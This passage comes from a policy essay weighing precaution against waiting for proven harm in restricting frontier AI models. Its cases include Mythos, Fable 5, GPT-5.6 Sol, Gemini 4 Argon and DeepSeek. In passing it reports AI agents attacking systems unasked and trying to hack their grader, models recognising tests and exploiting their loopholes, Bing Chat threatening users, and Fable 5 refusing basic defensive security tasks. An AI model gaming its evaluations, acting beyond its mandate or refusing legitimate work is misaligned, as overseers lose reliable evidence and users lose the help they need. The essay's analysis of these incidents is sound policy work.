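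The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports two of the test results that supported the decision. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

Stronger evidence came when Glasswing's partners used Mythos. By early June, they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*, citing the company's first update in May, reports that most partners had each found hundreds in their own software.

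In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched. The last complaint may have been premature. The report he was discussing came out about a month after the launch, and Anthropic explains in it that finders normally wait 90 days before disclosing a flaw so that there is time to fix it.

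VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. The main ledger listed 82 CVE identifiers, a separate CVE list had only 70, and VulnCheck could not reconcile either number with the 421 fixes Anthropic claimed. Anthropic's figure may be right, because maintainers can fix a flaw without anyone giving it an identifier, but outsiders had no good way to check. VulnCheck still considers such AI tools extremely useful for finding vulnerabilities.

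There is good evidence that Mythos can find many serious flaws, but less evidence that it was far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic feared a wave of attacks after an open release, but nobody could observe whether one would follow because Anthropic did not release the model openly. The Next Web reported that a small group from a private online forum gained unauthorised access to Mythos on launch day. This was the closest thing to a test, and The Next Web mentions no attack by the group. However, it is unclear how they got in, and the behaviour of a few forum members is a poor guide to what criminals or a hostile government would do with the model.

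### The White House and a wider Glasswing

In late April, Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to Glasswing, and the White House objected. Political Wire's *White House Opposes Plan to Expand Access to Mythos* (2026) quoted the Wall Street Journal's report of the objection on April 30. It is unclear how formal the objection was. The Next Web reported that officials told the company they disagreed with the plan, while Lee (2026), in *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, describes an "administration action" that blocked it. Neither account mentions a legal order.

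Officials gave two reasons: more users meant more opportunities for misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the NSA was already using. David Sacks was among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

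The second reason makes this a doubtful case of precaution. Officials who thought Mythos too dangerous for another 70 companies would have opposed the plan, but so would officials who only wanted to keep a scarce tool available to the NSA. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted.

On June 2 Anthropic expanded the programme after several weeks of what it calls close collaboration with the government, its partners and the security industry. It added about 150 organisations, more than twice the number that officials had resisted five weeks earlier. The new organisations came from 15 countries and brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

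Officials suspected that one later partner, the South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. That suspicion is the closest thing to public evidence that wider access was dangerous, but it was about the company's connections, not anything the company was known to have done with Mythos.

### Thirteen days for Sol, thirteen for Argon

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026, and released it to the general public 13 days later, on July 9. Google also took 13 days to release Gemini 4 Argon, from September 30 to October 13. Both companies were worried about cyberattacks and first gave access to a small group of trusted users. The US government had asked for OpenAI's delay, whereas Google chose its own.

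Before the launch, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' abilities, and the officials asked it to begin with a limited preview. The company submitted customers' names and the government gave feedback. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that about 20 customers had approval at the start. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI was the first American company to launch a frontier model under a government-managed access list.

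*OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. In practice, OpenAI had little freedom, because the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's best models offline two weeks earlier and the framework for voluntary reviews that President Trump ordered on June 2 did not exist yet. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model more widely only after the administration approved. By then CAISI had evaluated the model, and Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross took part in the approval process.

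The restriction also covered two smaller models, Terra and Luna, so concern about Sol alone does not fully explain it. OpenAI describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, so withholding Terra would have prevented little additional risk unless its hacking skills had improved more than its general ones. That is possible, since OpenAI says that all three models improved strongly on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, when they had more time to reason.

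The administration's treatment of the two companies is also hard to reconcile. Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 institutions on the same day that Sol went to about 20 customers, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and appeared slightly more capable. Perhaps officials were more comfortable because many of those institutions had worked with an earlier Mythos for weeks. Critics complained that the government had published no criteria for such choices. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the system an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules, and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders as well as ordinary users.

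Before the preview, OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips searching for universal jailbreaks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. His description does not show whether the reviewers found real weaknesses that OpenAI then repaired, in which case the delay did some good, or found nothing important, in which case it was a short false alarm.

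Google also let the US government examine Argon early, and said it would gather testers' feedback before releasing the model widely. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, who wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme that gave the first users access to Argon, which was for high-priority defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that these defenders could use the model without its usual guardrails. Google said it had already found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide.

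Google probably delayed Argon's release to subscribers to give defenders a head start, and does not seem to have been waiting for a verdict on whether the model was safe. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote on the first day that the model was "rolling out soon", and two weeks later subscribers had it in the Gemini app and in Google Search (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*). A head start can be worthwhile even if the model turns out to be less dangerous than people feared. The delay also did Google little harm and drew attention to how powerful the model was.

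Google's choice was not entirely free of politics either. It announced Argon a day after its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and other technology leaders signed an accord at the White House promising to police the risks of their own systems. Still, outsiders could examine Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which has chapters on cyber misuse, resistance to jailbreaks and independent testing.

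### DeepSeek

The restrictions on DeepSeek were about a different danger, the handling of users' data. In January 2025, the Chinese company released a free chatbot app alongside a model called R1. The app sent users' data to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and on what legal basis. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and, on January 30, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data.

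South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission raised doubts about the privacy policy of DeepSeek's app and about data going to other companies. On the commission's advice, DeepSeek halted new downloads in mid-February, but people who already had the app could keep using it. In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text people typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped that transfer and revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on April 28.

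The Korean findings also made the Italian authority's concern look reasonable. So did a decision that June by Berlin's data protection commissioner, who concluded that the app unlawfully transferred users' data to China. These findings only partly confirm the concern, because neither regulator was ruling on Italian law or Italian users.

Australia, Taiwan and US states including Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from government devices within weeks of R1's release, because they feared the Chinese state would read official information. They published little evidence that it had obtained any. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than leading American ones, and easier to hijack when they carried out tasks for a user. Those weaknesses don't show whether the Chinese government was reading what officials typed into the app.

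Investigators could resolve the Korean case because the question was where the data had gone, and they could trace data that had already left the country. When regulators fear that a model will make an attack possible, investigators have no such evidence to trace before the attack happens.

The DeepSeek restrictions also did not cover the R1 model itself. Anyone could download its files and run them on their own computer without sending anything to DeepSeek. This was not a problem if the danger was how the app handled data. If regulators had been worried about R1's hacking skills, restricting the app would have achieved very little.

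### Conditions for lifting a restriction

DeepSeek knew that it had to bring its app into line with Korean privacy law, and the Korean commission had identified where the app fell short. OpenAI had only a general expectation that Sol would become widely available within weeks. It could address reviewers' concerns, but there was no published standard for showing that it had done enough. Anthropic was in a similar position in April, when officials objected to expanding Glasswing without announcing what would change their minds.

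A developer that restricts its own model doesn't have this problem, because it decides when to lift the restriction. But it also has a stake in that decision. Google could declare Argon's testing complete whenever it was ready to sell the model, and no outside body had to agree.

Even when a restriction has a stated condition for lifting it, people may never find out whether it was necessary. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's extra protections if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. But it set no deadline for reaching a conclusion, and it soon had more capable models that needed the same protections, so the answer for Opus 4 then made little practical difference.

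## The case for acting on early signals

Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out a danger, without having to show that the danger was real. Supporters of early action want governments to be able to do the same. They argue that a regulator who waits for proof of harm will usually get it only after people have been hurt. Some of the harms feared from frontier models, such as an epidemic started with an engineered virus, would also be too large to let happen once and then learn from.

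The idea of acting before a danger is confirmed is older than the AI industry. Environmental and public-health campaigners developed it in disputes over chemicals, radiation and pollution, and called it the precautionary principle. The name covers at least three rules, which could lead to different decisions about a model like Fable 5.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Governments adopted the weak version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This removes one excuse for delay but does not oblige anyone to act. A government can still decide that a threat is minor, or that a measure costs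 too much for what it would achieve. The principle later entered European law, where courts have set their own conditions for using it.

The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of a foundation in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, even if the harm is not serious or the measures are not cost-effective. It also moves the burden of proof to whoever proposes the activity. Supporters thought the existing arrangement was unfair to the public. One objection, found in a text among the environmental-justice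 documents of California's environment agency (CalEPA, 2016), was that the law treated dangerous products as "innocent until proven guilty".

Under the weak version, the US Commerce Department could not have dismissed Amazon's jailbreak report merely because nobody had traced an attack to Fable 5. It would still have had to judge how serious the threat was and whether it justified taking the model offline. Under the strong version, Anthropic would have had to show that Fable 5 was safe before launching it, which developers probably could not do for any model. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, so the strong version, read literally, would probably have kept every frontier model off the market.

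In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle but defends a narrower one. He argues that when regulators face a possible catastrophe and cannot say how likely it is, they should give the worst outcome special weight. Paying for protection then makes sense for roughly the same reason as buying fire insurance. If the harm would be irreversible, regulators should also be willing to pay something to keep their options open until more is known. They must still consider what the protection costs and whether it could cause a catastrophe of its own.

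Sunstein's rule would cover a model that might help someone start an epidemic, but not one that might help someone break into a single company. His point about irreversibility applies most strongly to models whose files anyone can download. It applies less to Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off, though an attack before the shutdown could still have done permanent damage.

### Whether the missing evidence will arrive

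Waiting is reasonable if better evidence will come before the harm does. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities rapidly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. More than 100 experts helped with the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. Supporters of early action often describe the same dilemma, but they cannot claim the report as an endorsement because it makes no policy recommendations.

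One finding by Bengio and colleagues supports acting early. Developers now find it harder to test models reliably before release, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. If they are right, another six months of testing might leave a regulator no more certain than before. But unreliable tests can also produce false alarms, since a model that passes a hacking exercise by cheating looks more capable than it is.

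Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can stop that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could not learn from the failure.

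Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it. That record made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. AI companies also fund much of AI research, which gives them influence over which questions researchers study.

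Casper and colleagues draw a comparison with the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries, which for years answered calls for regulation by asking for more research. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company do this and later regretted it. Green said that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

The comparison shows that people have asked for evidence in bad faith, but someone who asked for it in June 2026 may simply have wanted to see it. Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who favours evidence-based AI policy. Their point about who holds the information fits the June dispute better than the comparison does, because the government did not share its evidence.

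Their proposals are milder than the tobacco comparison might suggest. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures that would produce evidence, including:

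- registering frontier models with the government
- risk assessments by the developer and by independent assessors
- prompt reports of serious incidents
- documented procedures for shutting a model down
- protection for whistleblowers

By their count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025. The United States and Britain each had one, a government institute for studying AI.

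They argue that ignorance about risks is a reason to adopt such measures sooner, but concede that it can also be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive limits. Their argument therefore gives a regulator much more support for demanding a developer's test records on a doubtful signal than for taking the model offline. They also call the burden of extra registration paperwork practically negligible, which is plausible for a company of Anthropic's size but less obviously true of all 15 measures together.

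### The argument from speed

AI development moves much faster than regulation usually does. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He writes that four years earlier, models struggled to produce a single sensible line of code, and that by 2026 they were writing most of the software at the leading AI companies.

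METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this speed by estimating a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and by the time of the report public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

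At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a regulator spends a year confirming that a model is dangerous, the newest models will by then handle tasks about ten times as long, and the answer may be almost useless even if it is correct. Something like this happened with Opus 4, whose successors made the question about it largely irrelevant.

The horizon measures ability mostly on software tasks, and a model that can work for ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as dangerous. The pace of AI is also a better reason to avoid waiting for years than to give a company only 90 minutes. By the same arithmetic, the horizon grew by only about 12% during the 18 days of the June controls. A brief suspension therefore seems to delay progress very little, but officials could also have spent two weeks checking Amazon's report without falling far behind.

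### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In June, Amodei told officials that Amazon's finding did not carry the risk they feared. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies across the industry must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work has time to catch up. These positions are compatible, since a narrow jailbreak that weaker models can reproduce may matter little even if the general trend is dangerous.

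He gives two reasons for changing his mind. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. He fears that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could move too fast for people to understand and control the results.

Amodei's other reason is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

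Amodei argues that people should act on a small harm because the same behaviour would be disastrous in a stronger system. The incident is better evidence than most risk signals because the agents attacked real targets. But it is weaker evidence that a disaster will follow, since that also depends on how quickly the agents' abilities grow, whether developers correct the behaviour and how much defences improve.

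The essay also considers what people would do with the time gained by a delay. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Models now misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

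His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

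*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. In Casper and colleagues' terms, these are mostly process measures. The legislation would also include two substantive measures, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and more general pacing of the frontier. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

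Karpf (2026), one of the plan's critics, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he asks why the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company could well benefit if all its rivals slowed down at the same time. But Karpf's objection is to letting companies set the pace, and a government that accepted it might regulate sooner.

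In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* finds three implicit claims in an open letter on pacing that OpenAI and Anthropic supported: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that creating an option to slow down is a good response. Someone could accept the first two claims but reject the third, for example because they doubt that anyone could enforce a slower pace abroad.

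### What happened after earlier warnings

Supporters of early action also rely on history. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, includes the case of asbestos. A British factory inspector reported its harmful effects in 1898, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, all the case studies in the first volume involved real dangers that regulators failed to act on in time. The editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, but received no suitable ones.

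The agency's cases show how much damage can follow when governments ignore a warning, but the editors chose dangers that had already turned out to be real, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often warnings are right.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

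A case counted as genuine only if the authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. The researchers looked first for reviews by international scientific bodies, then by national ones, and turned to journal articles if they found neither. The list that Hansen and Tickner later published divides the 88 cases as follows.

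| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science was unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the suspected risk | 11 | Autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk created another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

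The most expensive of the four false alarms began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed tens of millions of people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population, saying that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The epidemic never came, and after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, they had reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

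One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed the idea, and some officials thought distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. That was a real difficulty, but stockpiling would have let the government prepare early without exposing 40 million people to the vaccine.

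The other three cases were less dramatic. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism did not apply to humans. The Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop. The Food and Drug Administration was slow to allow irradiated food, which later reviews found safe.

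Hansen and colleagues conclude that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Finding four real false alarms among 88 alleged ones cannot support such a broad conclusion. Most of the 88 came from four works, largely by critics of health scares and regulation. These critics presumably chose examples they thought were strong, so it is significant that so many failed. But their lists were not a sample of precautionary restrictions, so 4 in 88 is not a rate of false alarms. Such lists would probably omit a harmless product that regulators delayed and everyone then forgot.

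The standard of proof also keeps the number of confirmed needless restrictions low, because scientists can seldom be highly confident that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If all 32 unresolved cases were needless restrictions, the total would be 36. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how much the total depends on the unresolved cases.

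*Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argues that Hansen and colleagues labelled highly uncertain risks as "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but they stand by the overall result. Tickner had taken part in the Wingspread conference, which matters because so many of the verdicts depend on judgment, though it does not make the count wrong.

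The same standard would find hardly any false alarms in AI, however badly regulators behaved, because developers replace models within months and investigators rarely return to an old one to establish that it was harmless. Nobody has clearly established whether most of the AI restrictions since 2019 were false alarms, so the 2007 method would count them as unresolved. The historical studies are good evidence that critics exaggerate how many false alarms they can prove, but they provide little evidence of how many there are.

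### The objection that precaution forbids every option

Sunstein's main criticism, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precautions themselves. A new medicine may have dangerous side effects, so a regulator who must prevent every threat of harm cannot approve it. But patients may die while they wait, so the regulator cannot delay it either. Sunstein argues that people think the principle gives them an answer because they notice one of the risks and overlook the other.

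In the swine flu programme, for example, a measure meant to protect people probably harmed some of them. Fable 5 is another example, because leaving it online might have helped attackers, but withdrawing it took a tool away from people who repair software. If Anthropic had to prove that the model was harmless, then by the same logic the Commerce Department should have had to prove that withdrawing it was harmless, and neither could have done so.

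Philosophers also disagree about whether the principle is logically consistent as a decision rule. Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that it is not, and Boyer-Kassem replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017) that Peterson had not proved his case. This reply does not answer Sunstein, because even a consistent rule could forbid every available option.

Defenders of precaution can add two conditions to answer the objection that it rules out every option because each carries some risk. The first is a threshold like the one in the Rio Declaration, so that only serious or irreversible threats justify a restriction. A regulator can then choose whenever only one option carries such a threat. The second is a duty to review the restriction as evidence comes in. Hansen and Tickner recommend building such reviews into every decision, and say that regulators must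 be ready to change their minds.

The threshold works well when one option is much more dangerous than the other. With Opus 4, the feared harm was a weapon that could kill large numbers of people, and the main drawback of the added classifiers was that they blocked some questions about a narrow range of subjects. The threshold works badly when both options could end in disaster. An AI model that finds flaws in hospital software could help criminals shut hospitals down or help engineers stop them. Amodei's rejection of a pause has the same difficulty, because he fears both a reckless race and authoritarian states winning it.

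A severity threshold also doesn't account for probability. Almost anyone can describe a catastrophe that a frontier model might conceivably cause, and if a description were enough, every model would qualify for restriction. Regulators therefore also need to require some minimum of credible evidence. The precautionary principle was supposed to help them decide how much to require.

Requiring regulators to review a restriction limits the damage from a false alarm, provided the review has a deadline and the developer knows what it must show. South Korea's privacy regulator came close to meeting these conditions with DeepSeek. The June order against Anthropic did not, although it ended sooner. Without such conditions, a mistaken restriction can last for years. For example, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and did not allow irradiated spices until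 1983. A review also cannot undo an attack that defenders would have prevented with the restricted model. And while a model is offline, nobody learns how people would use it.

Sometimes a regulator can reduce a suspected danger without a ban. In the late 1970s, American officials learned that nitrites in cured meat could form substances that cause cancer. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people too. The Department of Agriculture instead lowered the amount in bacon and required an added ingredient that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the suspect substances. Adding a new classifier to an AI model is a similar remedy, except that attackers look for ways around classifiers.

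Sunstein's criticism that precaution rules out every option does not apply to a version with a severity threshold and a duty to review. But regulators can apply those two conditions only by comparing the dangers of acting with those of waiting, as Sunstein wanted. The principle does not settle that comparison, but it can keep them from ignoring a serious signal for lack of proof, and it gives them a reason to start with measures they can quickly reverse.

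On June 12, that would have justified demanding test records from Amazon and Anthropic within days, and perhaps a short suspension if the records were alarming. It would not have justified withdrawing both models the same evening without stating the conditions for restoring them, unless officials had much stronger evidence than they have published.

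## The case for waiting for demonstrated harm

The argument for waiting rests largely on the belief that people discover which technologies are dangerous mainly by using them and correcting what goes wrong. Keeping a model offline prevents attackers from using it, but it also prevents anyone from learning from its use. Supporters of waiting therefore think a government that restricts a technology too early may never find out whether it needed to.

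Those who favor waiting differ over how much proof they want. Some would let governments act only after a product has hurt somebody. The security experts who protested against the June 2026 order had a narrower objection, that Fable 5 gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. A government could answer that claim about marginal risk without showing that anyone had been hurt.

### Learning from small errors

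The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the general argument in his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*. He compared anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means learning from errors and recovering in better shape. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book, explains why he usually preferred resilience. In a free society, very many people try new things on a small scale, and some of them come to harm. Everyone else learns about the hazard before committing to a response. A central authority that forbids risky attempts also prevents people from learning from them.

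Wildavsky argued that "there can be no safety without risk", and he thought bans could make people less safe even when the banned product was slightly harmful. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, summarises his example of chemicals and drugs with very low toxicity and a long record of use. If regulators ban one, people may replace it with another they know much less about. He also objected to rules that require the "safest" accepted practice, because they stop anyone from trying a better one.

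Amazon's discovery partly fits this account. Researchers found the bypass and Anthropic blocked it before anyone had publicly tied Fable 5 to an attack. Wildavsky could have called the bypass a small error that people found and corrected. But Anthropic blocked it while the government was keeping the model offline, so the episode does not show how quickly the company would have acted otherwise.

Wildavsky thought society should sometimes try to prevent large harms in advance, according to the book description on Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* page. He considered this the inferior strategy in most cases.

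### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, turned a similar preference into a rule for technology policy. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that if innovators need officials' approval before they launch something new, people will get fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower economic growth.

*The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) applies this reasoning to AI. It acknowledges many hybrid approaches but treats the law's starting point as the crucial choice, because that determines who must make the case when the evidence is inconclusive. Thierer puts this burden on whoever wants to stop an activity, rather than on whoever proposes it, as the Wingspread statement did.

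Thierer would still have the government enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards and guidance without legal force, according to Winter and Bullock in *Radical Optionality*. Prosecutors could charge a criminal who used Fable 5 to break into a hospital, but no official would have withdrawn the model beforehand.

Thierer makes an exception in R Street's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, where he accepts stronger grounds for precaution when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". If he requires all five conditions, very few risk signals would qualify. The harm Anthropic feared from Claude Opus 4 was catastrophic and irreversible, but nobody had shown that it was probable or immediate. Sunstein would still give such a danger special weight, so he and Thierer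 disagree mainly about what to do when the odds are unknown.

Thierer's main cautionary example is nuclear power, which he says precaution drove "out of existence". That is an exaggeration, since reactors still generate nearly a fifth of American electricity. But the example shows why restrictions are hard to judge, because people can count the victims of an accident more easily than the benefits of power stations that nobody built. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes a milder position. It accepts that lawmakers are sometimes sensible to act ahead of a technology, but argues that the urge to legislate is more often stronger than the reasons for doing so.

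### The security experts' letter

Poireault (2026) reports in *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* that 54 security chiefs, practitioners and vendors sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross two days after the June order. The letter soon had more than 100 signatories, including Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Joe Levy, chief executive of the security company Sophos.

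The cybersecurity executives first argued that the order removed little danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*, quotes them as saying that Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and writing exploits but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the executives regularly used other models for security audits. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that OpenAI's Daybreak offered similar help finding and repairing flaws, yet the Commerce Department did not restrict it.

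They also expected any American advantage to be short-lived, writing that Chinese models were "only months behind the best American models" and that the Chinese government probably had access to better ones than the public knew about. Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic, similarly predicted in Luta Security's post that many foreign or downloadable models would match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. American export controls cannot restrict those models.

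They also argued that restrictions hurt defenders most. A company that obeys the law stops using a restricted model at once, while a criminal can switch to another model or use a stolen account. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* includes a comment that "defenders are bound by policy" and attackers are not. Fable 5's safeguards had already frustrated defenders, and on launch day security staff joked online about the basic defensive tasks it refused.

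The claim that Mythos is not unique is in tension with the claim that defenders lose most. If other models do these tasks equally well, attackers gain little from Mythos, but defenders can switch to those models too. One answer is that a sudden withdrawal is disruptive even when substitutes exist. William Wright, who runs Closed Door Security and did not sign the letter, told Poireault that cutting off access so suddenly would cause huge logistical problems. He also thought the government's reaction suggested that the worries about jailbreaks were real. Another answer is that defenders try to find every serious flaw in a system while an attacker may need only one, so a slightly better model could be worth more to defenders. That is plausible but harder to check than the claim about disruption.

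The prediction about rivals was still unconfirmed in June, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol soon confirmed part of it. However, the US government can restrict American models, so the signatories' argument depends more on Chinese ones, and any claim that China's government had secret models as good as Mythos was a guess.

Even if the forecast was right, a few months can be valuable. Glasswing's partners used such a period to find thousands of serious flaws. A temporary lead is therefore a reason to keep a model from the public while defenders use it, but a poor reason for the June order, which also took the model away from defenders.

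Some signatories also had a commercial interest in the outcome. Several work for companies that sell security products, many use frontier models in their own work, and at least one came from Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers. Losing a useful tool could cost them money. However, security chiefs also have to clean up after attacks, which gives them good reason to fear a model that gave intruders a large advantage. Their comparison of the models is worth taking seriously because they have long experience with competing ones. Their opinion of Amazon's findings is weaker evidence, because Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the report.

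The letter's signatories objected to the evidence and procedure behind this particular order, not to government involvement in AI safety. They asked for an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing risks, and some of them might well support a different order.

### The race with China

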